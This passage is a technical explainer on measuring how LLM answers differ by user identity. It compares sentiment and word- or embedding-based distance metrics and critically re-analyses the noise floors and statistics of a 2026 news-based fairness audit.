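The range depends only on the two most extreme answers. If eight answers score 0.9 and one scores 0.4, the range is 0.5. It is also 0.5 if five score 0.9 and four score 0.4, although the model has now treated almost half of the groups less warmly. The MAD is 0.10 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. But an auditor who worries about one group being singled out may prefer the range, because a single outlier affects the MAD less as the bundle grows.

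Neither number uses more than one score per group, and a model can give the same person quite different answers from one run to the next. Suppose every answer to A scores 0.5, while half the answers to B score 0.1 and half score 0.9. The averages are equal, but B gets a much less predictable service. Huang and colleagues capture such differences by comparing the whole distribution of scores. Their measure is the Wasserstein-1 distance, which for scores between 0 and 1 is

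W₁ = E |P(S_A > τ) − P(S_B > τ)|

Here S_A and S_B are the scores of random answers to A and B, and τ is a threshold equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. For each threshold, the auditor finds the share of answers above it for A and for B and takes the difference. The distance is the average of those differences. In the example, the shares differ by 0.5 for every threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 and are equal elsewhere, so the distance is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. With only one answer per person, the measure is the gap between the two scores, so an auditor needs many runs to get any benefit from it.

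Huang and colleagues generated 1,000 sentences for each prompt. GPT-2's continuations tended to be more positive when the prompt described a friend as a baker than as an accountant, and the distance between the two sets of scores was 0.13. They computed an "individual fairness" score by averaging the distances between all pairs of identities over ten sentence templates. Their "group fairness" score is the average distance between each group's scores and the scores of all groups combined. Researchers still use variations of this approach. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (2025) applies one to gender and nationality, using a BERT classifier to score the sentences.

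They also retrained two language models, which reduced these distances but made the continuations less relevant to the prompt. At the strongest setting of one method, the share of continuations that mentioned the occupation in the prompt fell from 9.9% to 1.8% for the model trained on news. A model can therefore have a low sentiment disparity because its output doesn't reflect what users say about themselves, even when that information should affect the answer.

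### Why more groups give a larger range

Chance alone produces some range, and it produces more when a bundle has more answers, because adding an answer can widen the range but never narrow it. If the scores vary only by chance and follow a bell curve, the expected range is 1.13 standard deviations for two answers, 2.33 for five and 2.97 for nine. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the average range would be 0.23 for five identities and 0.30 for nine, even if identity had no effect on the model's answers.

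The number of groups affects comparisons between kinds of identity. Haque and colleagues' audit has five political identities and nine socioeconomic ones, so noise alone would make the socioeconomic range about 28% larger than the political range. The MAD is much less sensitive to the number of groups. Under the same assumptions, its expected value rises only about 5%, from 0.71 to 0.75 standard deviations. The exact figures will differ in practice because VADER scores don't follow a bell curve, especially when many of them are close to 1.

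Averaging over many bundles doesn't remove this noise, because the range and the MAD are never negative and so chance differences can't cancel out. They do tend to cancel out in a difference between two averages as the auditor collects more answers, since that difference can be positive or negative. To estimate how much chance adds to the average range or MAD, the auditor can run one unchanged prompt as many times as there are identities, score those answers as if they were a bundle, and repeat this for enough questions to get a stable average.

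## How meaning scores are computed and what else they pick up

To compare two answers by content, an auditor turns each one into a list of numbers, called a vector, and measures how far apart the vectors are. The numbers can be word counts, weighted word counts (TF-IDF) or the output of a neural network (a sentence embedding). Two answers can score as the same in meaning with one of these methods and as different with another.

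### Cosine distance on word counts

The simplest vector records how many times an answer uses each word and ignores the order. Auditors usually compare vectors by their cosine similarity, which *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025) defines as

cos(A, B) = A · B / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

The numerator of cosine similarity is the sum, over all words, of the word's count in one text times its count in the other. The denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths, and a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared counts. With word counts, the similarity is 1 if both texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they have no words in common. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity.

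In the jobs example, A's answer was "Good news for you: employers are hiring. Ask your manager for a raise." B's answer was the same except that it ended with "Ask your landlord for more time." Each answer uses "for" twice and eleven other words once, so its squared length is 4 + 11 = 15. "For" contributes 2 × 2 = 4 to the numerator, and the eight other shared words contribute 1 each. The similarity is therefore 12/15 = 0.80 and the distance is 0.20, although the difference in sentiment is zero.

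Now suppose that only the first word of A's answer changes, from "Good" to "Bad". The new version's similarity to the original is 14/15, so the distance is 0.07. VADER's score falls from 0.44 to -0.54, because it rates "bad" at -2.5. Neither score can replace the other, because the change of advice affected only the word distance, while the change from good news to bad affected the word distance slightly and sentiment greatly.

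The table compares A's original answer with five edited versions.

| Change to A's answer | Word distance | Change in VADER score |
|---|---|---|
| "manager" becomes "supervisor" | 0.07 | 0 |
| "Good" becomes "Bad" | 0.07 | -0.98 |
| "Ask" becomes "Never ask" | 0.03 | 0 |
| "Let me know how it goes" added at the end | 0.15 | 0 |
| "manager for a raise" becomes "landlord for more time" | 0.20 | 0 |

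A synonym has the same effect on the word distance as an opposite, since both replace one word with another. The polite closing sentence has about five times the effect of "never", although "never" reverses the advice. Some changes affect neither score. The two accounts of a strike that swapped "brave" and "greedy" contain the same words, so their word distance is zero and their VADER scores are equal.

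### TF-IDF

Common words can dominate a word count. An answer that uses "the" 20 times gets 400 units of squared length from that word alone, while a word like "landlord" might contribute one. TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) corrects for this by giving more weight to words that appear in fewer texts. In the default version in scikit-learn, a widely used software library, the weight of a word is

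count × (ln((1 + N) / (1 + n)) + 1)

Here N is the number of texts in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. If the collection is just the two jobs answers, each use of a shared word counts as 1 and each use of an unshared word as 1.41. The similarity becomes 12 / (12 + 3 × 1.41²) = 0.67, so the distance rises from 0.20 to 0.33. (By default, scikit-learn also drops one-letter words such as "a", which would make the distance 0.29.)

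TF-IDF still treats two texts as having the same meaning only if they use the same words, but it gives more weight to distinctive words. The distance between two answers also depends on the rest of the collection, so an auditor can't directly compare TF-IDF distances from different audits. Haque and colleagues used TF-IDF for their main semantic score, although they call the resulting vectors embeddings.

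### Sentence embeddings

An encoder is a neural network that converts a text into a sentence embedding, a vector with a fixed number of values, often several hundred. Developers train encoders on pairs of texts so that related texts get similar vectors. Two answers can therefore have similar vectors even if they share few words. For example, the vector for "ask your supervisor for a pay increase" should be similar to the one for "ask your manager for a raise".

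Encoders do well on standard tests that use people's ratings of how similar pairs of sentences are. The best one in *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) scored almost 89 out of 100. But Cao (2025) points out in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* that these ratings mostly reflect topic. On the usual scale, converted to run from 0 to 1, a pair gets 0 if the sentences are about different topics, 0.4 if they share some details, and 0.6 if they are roughly equivalent but differ in something important.

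An encoder's similarities don't follow that scale. Cao found that most encoders gave similarities between 0.2 and 0.8 to pairs that people had rated between 0 and 0.2, and one family, E5, gave them between 0.6 and 1. This is a problem for audits with a fixed pass mark. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an audit tool that passes a pair of answers if their similarity exceeds a threshold set by the tester (0.7 in its example). With an E5 encoder, many pairs of unrelated answers might pass. To deal with this, *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also measures the similarity of randomly paired texts, which shows how high the scores are when the texts have no particular connection.

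### The average distance within a bundle

For a bundle of n answers, the usual disparity is the mean pairwise distance:

D = (2 / (n(n − 1))) Σ d(i, j), summed over all pairs i < j

Here d(i, j) is the cosine distance between answers i and j. If a third user, C, gets the same answer as A, the three distances are 0.20, 0.20 and 0, and D is 0.13.

Like the MAD, this average can be small even when the model treats one group differently. If seven of eight users get A's answer and one gets B's, only 7 of the 28 pairs differ and D is 0.05. If the users split four and four, D is 0.11. An auditor worried about one group should also look at each answer's average distance from the others.

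The range of sentiment scores tends to grow with the number of groups, but the mean pairwise distance doesn't, because it is an average over all pairs of answers. Like the range and the MAD, it still has a noise floor.

### What raises the score when the frame stays the same

The identity cue can raise the score if the model repeats it. If two users get exactly the same advice as A, but one answer begins "As a student" and the other "As a veteran", the word distance between the answers is 0.05, or 0.09 with TF-IDF weights calculated from the pair. TF-IDF increases the distance because an identity word tends to appear in only one answer in the bundle. Embeddings have a similar weakness with names. *What is in a name?* (2025) reports that names can affect similarity more than meaning does, and that removing them before computing the embeddings improves results on similarity tasks. Auditors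 can also remove identity words.

The length of the answers also affects the distance between them. Cosine similarity ignores the length of the vectors, so repeating an answer word for word has no effect, but longer answers usually contain new words, which can change the distance. The polite closing sentence in the table produced a distance of 0.15 without changing the advice. Added text can also hide a difference. If both jobs answers contained the same long background passage, with a squared vector length of 285 and none of the words in the original answers, their distance would fall from 0.20 to 0.01, even though the advice would differ as much as before. A small average distance between long answers is therefore weak evidence that they agree on every important point.

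Replacing words with synonyms raises word-count and TF-IDF distances, and encoders only partly solve this problem. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether language models' internal representations put a text closer to its paraphrase than to a different text with many of the same words. Both base and instruction-tuned models sometimes put the text with the shared words closer.

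Errors can look like framing too. In their audit, Haque and colleagues found an answer for a Hispanic user that said a sports story did not reinforce stereotypes "about conservatives". The model apparently mixed up two prompts. The mistake increases the distance from the other answers, but it isn't evidence that the model frames sport differently for Hispanic readers.

Random variation is harder to spot because each answer can look sensible. *Bring Your Own Prompts* (2024) gave five models 78 pairs of prompts such as "The man should work as ..." and "The woman should work as ...". The average cosine similarity between paired outputs was only 0.51 to 0.57, depending on the model, while the sentiment gap was at most 0.016. The paper concludes that the models respond to different groups in systematically different ways. They may, but a model can complete such a sentence in many ways, and two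 answers to the same prompt might differ almost as much. The similarity figures are hard to interpret without a noise floor, which would come from comparing repeated answers to the same prompt.

### Negation and antonyms

A semantic difference score can also be low when the meaning has been reversed. Cao compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and its negation. One popular encoder, bge-base, gave the paraphrase a similarity of 0.88 to the original and the negation 0.96. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) reports a similarity of 0.80, 0.87 or 0.96 between "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour", depending on the encoder.

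The problem can be worse in longer texts, where "not" is a smaller part of the whole. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a 44-word sentence saying that funding for a university grant programme "may be available". Changing the phrase to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original, but negating the sentence gave 0.98.

These are selected examples, so they don't show how often encoders fail. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. It takes pairs of paraphrases, changes the meaning of one sentence while keeping its structure, and tests 29 encoders on the results. The table gives the share of cases in which an encoder rated the altered sentence at least as similar to the original as the true paraphrase.

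| Change in meaning | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| A word replaced by its antonym | 31% |
| Negation | 29% |
| Roles swapped ("the tiger bites the snake") | 21% |
| A detail removed | 10% |
| A word replaced by a broader one | 9% |

The encoders therefore got most cases right, and some did much better than others. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) also found large differences between encoders when it compared how far negation and harmless noise moved a sentence's embedding. If the similarity scores for negated sentences overlap completely with those for noisy ones, the scores can't be used to distinguish negation from noise. On the same data, the overlap was 0.02 for one encoder and 0.67 for another. An auditor should test an encoder on a few negated answers before relying on it.

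Training encoders on negated sentences helps, but it can make them worse at document retrieval. Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, trained four encoders to separate sentences that differ by a negation or a swapped role. The similarity between sentences and their negations fell, but so did retrieval performance, by 8–9% for three encoders and 40% for the fourth. An auditor might accept that loss, since an audit doesn't require a good search engine. However, the training helped less with swapped roles than with negation.

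### Reading both answers together

An encoder turns each text into a vector separately. *Computation Over Geometry* (Deng, 2026) argues that this is the main limitation. Deng tested encoders on paraphrase and non-paraphrase pairs of sentences that share most of their words, with word overlap matched between the two kinds of pair. Most encoders had an AUC of 0.55 to 0.65, where AUC is the probability that a random paraphrase pair scores higher than a random non-paraphrase pair, and guessing gives 0.5. When Deng gave both sentences to a language model together and trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state, the AUC was 0.90 to 0.96 for most recent models.

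The test is deliberately difficult, and ordinary answers to two users will often differ more obviously. It also uses single sentences rather than paragraphs of advice. Its results are still a good reason to have a model read both answers together when a small change could matter. The auditor still has to check the model, since some commercial and open tools that score two texts together did no better than the encoders. Deng thinks this is because they score a passage's relevance to a query, which is a different task.

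Other researchers criticise cosine similarity itself. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) shows that it can give arbitrary results for some learned embeddings. Training may fix the dot product of two vectors, which is the numerator of the cosine formula, but leave their lengths and directions partly undetermined. This criticism applies less to encoders trained directly on cosine similarity. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found that cosine similarity between BERT's embeddings of individual words underestimates how similar people consider frequent words to be. Their result concerns words rather than whole answers, so its effect on an audit is uncertain.

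### Why a distance in content is not a measure of framing

Suppose an encoder did keep framing separate from everything else, with one part of the vector, c, for the frame and another, z, for topic, style and length. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, point out that the squared distance between two texts would still be a sum:

‖e₁ − e₂‖² = ‖c₁ − c₂‖² + ‖z₁ − z₂‖²

For vectors scaled to length 1, the left side is exactly twice the cosine distance. A large total could come entirely from z, and the auditor could not tell this from the score. Real encoders mix the two parts together, which makes them even harder to separate. The researchers suggest several ways to reduce the problem, such as replacing names with placeholders and rewriting texts to a similar length and style before scoring them.

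The count of a common word can make a score seem to detect a change of frame, as the flood item used earlier to separate framing from tone shows. The original blamed builders for covering a marsh and asked the council to restore it. The version with the same frame in new words has a word distance of 0.28 from the original, and the version that blames residents' old doors has a distance of 0.43. The gap depends on the word "the", which the original uses five times, the rewording four times and the reframed version twice. Without "the", both distances are 0.53.

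A frame classifier measures framing more directly. This model assigns each text a frame from a list, or an answer to a fixed question such as who is to blame. The auditor can then measure disparity as the share of pairs with different labels. Two answers with the same frame in different words should get the same label, and the auditor can see what changed as well as how much.

The result depends heavily on the categories. Under the 15 framing dimensions that Boydstun and colleagues use for news, both jobs answers would probably count as "economic", so the classifier would find no difference. Questions based on Entman's four functions would work better here, because one answer recommends asking for a raise and the other recommends asking for more time. Goel and colleagues used a narrow classifier of this kind to check whether a reply blamed distress on the writer's identity. A classifier can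 only find differences that its questions cover, while a distance can draw attention to unexpected ones. Comparing the answers claim by claim, as Xu and colleagues do, falls between these two methods.

Human coders can notice an omitted remedy or an unstated assumption and judge whether a difference is reasonable given what the user said. They are too slow to read every answer in a large audit, and they often disagree about frames, so at least two people should code a sample independently. Their labels can also show whether an automatic score works. Li, Yu and colleagues recommend starting with texts that experts agree are clear or borderline cases, then asking experts whether the score ranks them sensibly and which features seem to drive it. *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations* (Rystrøm, Burgos-Thorsen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related exercise in which experts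 state their own associations between texts, so that researchers can compare them with the distances in an embedding.

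## The 2026 news audit and how far its numbers go

Haque and colleagues designed their news audit to be run repeatedly on new stories, because companies keep updating their models and a fixed set of test questions can't show how a model explains events that have just happened. The method of building prompts, the Generalized Prompt Framework (the "GPF" in *GPF-LIVENEWS*), comes from *MonitorLLM* (2025), which describes a system for checking models against live news and reports tests of nine models. That system also checked for factual errors, but the 2026 audit examines only how answers differ between users.

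### How the audit works

Each prompt combines a news item from the BBC or Reuters, a user identity stated as "I am ...", and a type of question. The 42 identities cover six dimensions: gender and sexuality, socioeconomic position, geography, race and ethnicity, religion, and political orientation. The seven types of question, or prompt families, are impact, significance, community perspective, worldview and values, bias check, policy and action, and emotional response.

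For one news item, a model therefore writes 294 answers, one for each combination of 42 identities and seven prompt families. Haque and colleagues sort these into response bundles, each holding the answers to one prompt family for all the identities in one dimension. A political orientation bundle has five answers, and a socioeconomic one has nine. With six dimensions and seven prompt families, there are 42 bundles, which happens to equal the number of identities.

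Every bundle gets two scores. The semantic score measures how far apart the answers are by TF-IDF, the weighted word count, so it rises when a model uses different words for different identities. The sentiment score measures how much the answers' VADER scores differ.

The main study tested 26 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on four batches of news. The researchers accessed the models in March 2026. Three models produced no usable scores, and the other 23 produced 3,718 bundles with both scores, out of a possible 3,864.

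### Results by question and by identity

The table gives the average scores for each prompt family.

| Prompt family | Semantic score | Sentiment score |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and action | 0.072 | 0.510 |
| Bias check | 0.053 | 0.503 |
| Impact | 0.052 | 0.514 |
| Significance | 0.051 | 0.513 |
| Community perspective | 0.045 | 0.521 |
| Emotional response | 0.040 | 0.517 |
| Worldview and values | 0.040 | 0.517 |

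The averages for the six dimensions follow a similar pattern.

| Dimension | Semantic score | Sentiment score |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and sexuality | 0.070 | 0.522 |
| Socioeconomic position | 0.055 | 0.519 |
| Geography | 0.050 | 0.511 |
| Race and ethnicity | 0.049 | 0.511 |
| Religion | 0.040 | 0.516 |
| Political orientation | 0.039 | 0.502 |

In both tables, the highest semantic average is about 1.8 times the lowest, while the highest sentiment average is 4% above the lowest. Haque and colleagues conclude that the models change their emphasis, explanations and recommended actions more than their emotional tone.

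Policy and action prompts had the highest semantic score for all three companies. Across all combinations of dimension and prompt family, the average was highest for geography with policy and action (about 0.09) and lowest for religion with worldview and values (0.026). Models therefore seem to adapt their answers much more to a user's location when asked what a story means in practice than to a user's religion when asked about values.

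The sentiment differences are small only in the sense that their averages vary little across questions and kinds of identity. The overall sentiment average, 0.513, is about ten times the semantic average, 0.050. The two can't be compared directly, because two TF-IDF vectors can be at most 1 apart in cosine distance, while two VADER scores can be 2 apart. Still, the tables don't support the idea that all the answers in a bundle have nearly the same tone.

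A semantic score of 0.050 is also not large in itself. The two short answers about the jobs report, one advising the user to ask for a raise and the other to ask a landlord for more time, had a TF-IDF distance of 0.33. This comparison is rough because the two collections of texts differ and longer answers about the same news story share many names and details.

### How much of the pattern could be chance

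The averages for prompt families and dimensions are given without margins of error, but the published figures allow a rough estimate of them. Sentiment scores have a standard deviation of about 0.15 across bundles. Each prompt family has about 530 bundles, so the standard error of its average sentiment score is about 0.15/√530, or 0.0065.

Even if the type of question had no effect on sentiment, the seven averages would differ somewhat by chance. Minitab's *Unbiasing constants d2(), d3(), and d4()*, a table for statistical quality control, gives the expected range of seven values that vary only by chance as 2.70 standard deviations. Here that is 0.018, which matches the actual range (0.521 − 0.503). The six dimensions have a range of 0.020, compared with an expected 0.015. Neither range is good evidence that the sentiment score depends on the type of question or the kind of identity.

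The average semantic scores of the prompt families span a range of 0.032, far more than chance would explain. Individual scores have a standard deviation of about 0.048, so the range expected from chance alone is about 0.006.

These calculations treat the bundles as independent, but many concern the same story or come from the same model, so the true margins could be wider. They would have to be several times wider to explain the semantic differences.

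### Differences between models and batches of news

The sentiment score varies much more across companies. Google's models averaged 0.541, OpenAI's about 0.517 and Anthropic's 0.489. The 95% confidence intervals for Google (0.514 to 0.568) and Anthropic (0.473 to 0.505) don't overlap. The semantic averages were 0.056 for Google, 0.052 for Anthropic and 0.041 for OpenAI, and all three intervals overlap. The sentiment score is therefore more useful for telling the companies apart, although the semantic score is the one that separates the questions and the dimensions.

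Individual models differ even more. Among models with good coverage, the sentiment score runs from 0.464 for Claude-3.5-sonnet to 0.590 for Gemini-2.5-flash, about six times the gap between the highest and lowest dimensions. The score also depends on the news, and Google's average was 0.586 on the first batch of stories, then 0.546, 0.502 and 0.530 on later batches.

A model may have a high sentiment score because it gives more varied answers to everyone, rather than because it treats groups less evenly. Distinguishing these explanations would require a separate noise floor for each model.

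The models also rank differently on the two scores. Gemini-3-flash-preview had the lowest semantic score (0.031) but an above-average sentiment score (0.538), while Claude-3.5-sonnet had a fairly high semantic score (0.061) and a low sentiment score. Among models with good coverage, Haque and colleagues list the eight with the lowest semantic scores and the eight with the highest. Across these 16 models, the two scores correlate at only about -0.17.

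Most of the eight lowest semantic scores belonged to recent models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude-opus-4.6, and most of the highest belonged to older or smaller ones. Gemini-2.0-flash-lite had the highest score, 0.081. Gemini-3.1-pro-preview was an exception, scoring 0.061 even though it was new at the time.

Some of these figures depend heavily on the choice of stories. Gemini-2.5-flash's semantic score had a standard deviation of 0.041 across the four batches, more than half its average of 0.073, so a different month of news could easily change its position in the ranking. GPT-5.2's score varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.004.

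Haque and colleagues ran a separate test on 41 other models and nine news items. Semantic scores ranged from 0.026 for phi3:14b to 0.134 for gemma:7b, about a fivefold difference, while sentiment scores ranged only from 0.579 to 0.743. Many of these models answered questions about only one story, so the researchers treat the test as exploratory and don't compare its results with the main study.

### Two example stories

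The example that best fits the main finding is invented. Haque and colleagues ask readers to suppose that a BBC report on the US labour market had a semantic score of 0.084 for geography with policy and action, and 0.031 for religion with worldview and values. They explain that such scores would mean the model was changing which consequences it emphasised, such as wages, access to jobs or the cost of living. The figures only illustrate how to read the scores, but they are easy to mistake for results because the researchers call the story "Article Y", a name they also use for a real example.

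The real story is about the Houston Texans, an American football team that came back to beat the Jacksonville Jaguars by scoring 26 points in the last quarter. It has no obvious connection to anyone's identity. GPT-3.5 and Llama models often generated answers stating that the result was "unlikely to have a direct impact" on the user, and their answers varied little between groups.

DeepSeek's model connected the story to several groups. It mentioned that "football is popular in many Hispanic communities", linked the comeback to "grit and determination in rural life", and told a conservative user that the story fitted conservative values. Some answers that addressed users' finances described the game as a temporary escape from stress, while others noted that it wouldn't affect anyone's financial situation.

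All of these remarks are neutral or friendly, but they reflect different assumptions about the reader. A rural user might like the reference to grit or find it patronising, and neither score measures which. The example has no scores of its own, and the 23 models in the main study did not include any Llama or DeepSeek models. It shows what a change of emphasis can look like, but not how common such changes are.

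### What the controls reveal

To find out how much of each score comes from the identities, Haque and colleagues ran several control conditions.

| Condition | Semantic score | Sentiment score |
|---|---|---|
| Real identities | 0.050 | 0.513 |
| Real identities, paraphrased prompts | 0.048 | 0.511 |
| Neutral labels, such as "Group A" | 0.023 | 0.501 |
| No identity | 0.018 | 0.496 |
| The same identity and prompt, run repeatedly | 0.014 | 0.492 |

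The noise floor, measured from repeated runs, makes up 28% of the semantic score (0.014 out of 0.050) and 96% of the sentiment score (0.492 out of 0.513). Almost all of the sentiment score would therefore remain if every user had the same identity. This also explains much of the flatness in the tables, because differences look proportionally small when they are added to a large constant.

The comparison assumes that the repeated bundles resemble the real ones. The researchers repeated only a subset of the prompts, and if those covered duller stories than average, the true floor would be higher. The number of answers per bundle could also affect the comparison, because some measures of sentiment disparity increase with more answers.

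The neutral labels test whether any label at all changes the answers. They raised the semantic score from 0.014 to 0.023, a quarter of the increase that real identities produced. Part of that quarter may come from answers that repeat the label. The remaining three quarters depend on the identities themselves, although longer or more unusual identity words could account for some of that share.

Paraphrasing the prompts made almost no difference to either score, so the results don't depend on one particular wording.

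Haque and colleagues also separated stories with an obvious bearing on people's identities, such as immigration and healthcare, from neutral ones, such as sport and weather. The semantic score was 0.058 for the relevant stories and 0.039 for the neutral ones. Some of the variation may be reasonable, because a change in healthcare policy can affect users differently. But the neutral stories still scored well above the noise floor, and adapting a weather report to someone's religion is harder to justify.

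The sentiment scores were 0.519 for relevant stories and 0.507 for neutral ones. After subtracting the noise floor, the scores for neutral stories are a little over half those for relevant ones on both measures (0.025 against 0.044 for content, and 0.015 against 0.027 for sentiment). If this holds up, a story's relevance affects tone and content in about the same proportion. But the sentiment gap between the two kinds of story is only a little over twice its rough standard error, so it may be partly chance.

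### Putting the two scores on a common scale

Identity raised the semantic score by 0.036 above the noise floor and the sentiment score by 0.021. Haque and colleagues report both increases, but the two still can't be compared directly because the scales differ. One way round this, which is not in their paper, is to divide each increase by the standard deviation of that score between bundles:

semantic: (0.050 − 0.014) / 0.048 ≈ 0.75

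sentiment: (0.513 − 0.492) / 0.15 ≈ 0.14

By this calculation, identity shifts the semantic score by 0.75 standard deviations and the sentiment score by about a seventh of one, so the effect on content is about five times as large. This supports the main finding better than the raw averages do, because in those the sentiment figure is ten times the semantic one.

With the neutral labels as the baseline instead of repeated runs, the figures are about 0.56 and 0.08, so the choice of control doesn't reverse the result. The sentiment increase is probably not zero, because it is nearly three times its rough standard error, compared with about 15 times for the semantic increase.

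A standard deviation is an imperfect unit here because it includes differences between models, stories and questions, as well as random error in the score. If VADER measures tone badly, that error makes the standard deviation larger and the effect on tone look smaller. The figures of 0.75 and 0.14 therefore describe how easily each score can detect an effect of identity, not how large the differences would seem to someone reading the answers.

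Subtracting the noise floor also changes the comparison between prompt families. After subtracting 0.014, the semantic averages range from 0.026 for emotional response and for worldview and values to 0.058 for policy and action, a factor of 2.2. After subtracting 0.492, the sentiment averages range from 0.011 for bias check to 0.029 for community perspective, a factor of 2.6. The effect of identity therefore varies across prompt families at least as much, proportionally, for sentiment as for content.

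The factor of 2.6 comes from a gap of 0.018 between the highest and lowest averages, which is the gap expected from chance alone, so it is not evidence that tone depends more on the question than content does. The subtraction also assumes that every prompt family has the same floor. If answers about policy varied twice as much as average from run to run, their semantic floor would be 0.028 and their excess would be 0.044. Policy would still have the highest excess, but by a much smaller margin.

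### Do the results depend on TF-IDF and VADER?

Haque and colleagues repeated the scoring with a sentence encoder in place of TF-IDF and a neural sentiment classifier in place of VADER. Across the 3,718 bundles, the new semantic scores correlated with the originals at 0.80 to 0.82, and the new sentiment scores at 0.77 to 0.79. The policy and action prompt family still had the highest semantic score.

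This is reassuring about which bundles vary most, but TF-IDF and an encoder can share weaknesses, since both may be affected by length, repeated identity words and random changes of topic. A high correlation also doesn't show that the noise floor is similar. A classifier that scored repeated answers more consistently might reveal an effect of identity on tone that the noise in VADER's scores hides.

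### Which sentiment measure do the tables show?

Haque and colleagues describe three ways to summarise the VADER scores in a bundle: the range, the mean absolute deviation (MAD) and a silhouette score, which measures how clearly the values split into clusters. They call the range and the MAD their primary measures. The results tables label the column only as sentiment, and 0.513 would mean something very different under each measure.

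On this reading, the range between the most positive and most negative answers in an average bundle was about half a point, a quarter of the widest gap possible. However, chance alone should make the range about 28% larger for the nine socioeconomic identities than for the five political ones. With an overall average of 0.513, that would mean averages of about 0.44 for political orientation and 0.56 for socioeconomic position. The reported averages are 0.502 and 0.519, a difference of only about 3%.

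Real differences in tone could offset the effect of bundle size if models varied their tone much more between liberals and conservatives than between rich and poor. But the noise floor accounts for 96% of the score, which leaves little room for differences that large. The 28% figure assumes a bell curve, which VADER scores don't follow. But even scores spread evenly over an interval should have a range about 20% larger with nine answers than with five.

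The mean absolute deviation (MAD) should rise by only about 5% between five and nine identities, so the reported 3% is consistent with this reading, but the size of the MAD is a problem. Numbers drawn uniformly at random from the VADER scale, which runs from -1 to 1, are on average 0.5 away from the middle. A MAD of 0.492 in repeated runs would therefore mean that VADER's scores for answers to the same prompt were about as scattered as random numbers. This could happen if the answers mixed positive and negative words so evenly that a few changes of wording could swing the score between extremes. In that case, VADER would be almost useless for this audit.

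The low semantic floor is evidence against both the range and the MAD. If the semantic score is an average cosine distance, 0.014 means that repeated answers used almost the same words. With plain word counts, two answers that each contained 100 distinct words would be about that far apart if they differed in only one or two words. VADER scores for such similar answers should usually be close together, but with either measure they would have to be far apart on average.

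**The silhouette score.** An algorithm first has to sort the scores in a bundle into clusters. For each score, a is its average distance from the others in its own cluster and b is its average distance from those in the nearest other cluster. The documentation of scikit-learn's *silhouette_score* gives the formula as

(b − a) / max(a, b)

The bundle's result is the average of all its scores. The highest possible value is 1, and values near 0 mean that the clusters overlap.

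Shrinking all the differences by the same factor doesn't change the silhouette, because the formula divides one distance by another. Suppose four answers have VADER scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.80 and 0.90, and the algorithm groups the two low scores and the two high ones. For the first answer, a is 0.10 and b is 0.75, so its silhouette is 0.87. The average for all four is 0.86. If the scores were 0.50, 0.51, 0.57 and 0.58, the range would fall from 0.80 to 0.08, but the average silhouette would still be 0.86.

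A silhouette can also be fairly high when there are no real clusters. Seven evenly spaced scores, divided into the lowest three and the highest four, have a silhouette of 0.51, whether neighbouring scores are 0.2 or 0.002 apart. This would explain why the silhouettes for sentiment are all close to 0.5 and why repeated runs score almost as high as real identities.

There is also evidence that the reported sentiment scores are not silhouettes. Haque and colleagues say they prefer the range and the MAD because those are easier to interpret, and they treat a higher sentiment score as a larger variation in tone. The correlation of 0.79 between VADER and the neural classifier also seems too high for a silhouette, because two tools would seldom split the answers into equally neat clusters if the differences within a bundle were mostly noise. Finally, evenly spaced scores have a silhouette of 0.47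 for five answers and 0.54 for nine, which is a larger rise than the reported one. The size of the numbers still fits a silhouette best, so it remains unclear which measure was used.

How much the audit can show about tone depends on which statistic the column reports. If it is the range, VADER scores vary a great deal from run to run and identity adds little to that variation. If it is the MAD, the same is true, but the variation is so large that VADER could hardly have detected a change in tone. If it is the silhouette, the column doesn't measure the size of tone differences. The gap in tone between groups could double without changing the score, and the calculated effect on sentiment of 0.14 standard deviations would describe only how neatly the answers cluster. The semantic results don't depend on which statistic the column reports.

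### Other limits of the audit

Nobody labelled the answers for framing or judged whether the differences were fair. Haque and colleagues say their scores can only identify bundles for people to read. A high semantic score could come from stereotypes, helpful tailoring or mistakes, and a low score could come from a model that gives everyone the same bad answer. The audit's evidence about framing is also indirect, because TF-IDF measures differences in words.

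The prompts may make models adapt more than they would in everyday use. A user who begins a question about the news with "I am" and a group label seems to be asking for an answer that takes the label into account. Many real users never state their identity, or do so much earlier in a conversation. The stories were all in English and came from two news organisations, so the results may not apply to local news, social media or other languages.

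A few of the published figures don't quite agree. The text gives 26 as the number of models tried, but the appendix lists 31. The averages for identity-relevant and identity-neutral stories imply an overall semantic score of 0.052, but the published score is 0.050. The correlation between TF-IDF and the sentence encoder is 0.82 in one comparison and 0.80 in another, although the comparisons differ only in the sentiment tool, which shouldn't affect this correlation. These discrepancies are too small to change the semantic findings, but they are a reason not to rely on the third decimal place, where most of the sentiment differences are.

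Haque and colleagues have released their prompts, score tables and scripts to reproduce their results. Other researchers could use the scripts to check which measure the sentiment column contains. With each answer's VADER score, they could also calculate the range and MAD for every bundle and compare them with those from repeated runs of equal size.

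## Why meaning can move while tone stays level

In their news audit, Haque and colleagues found that a user's identity changed the content of models' answers more clearly than it changed their tone. This is partly because a sentiment score discards most of what is in a text. It may also be because companies train models to be pleasant to everyone. Logic and some geometry are enough to work out the first explanation, but the second needs experiments, and researchers have run only some of them.

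### Many texts share one score

The basic argument has three steps:

1. A sentiment tool gives every text exactly one number.
2. There are far more texts than numbers, so many different texts must have the same number.
3. Two answers with the same sentiment score can therefore differ in content.

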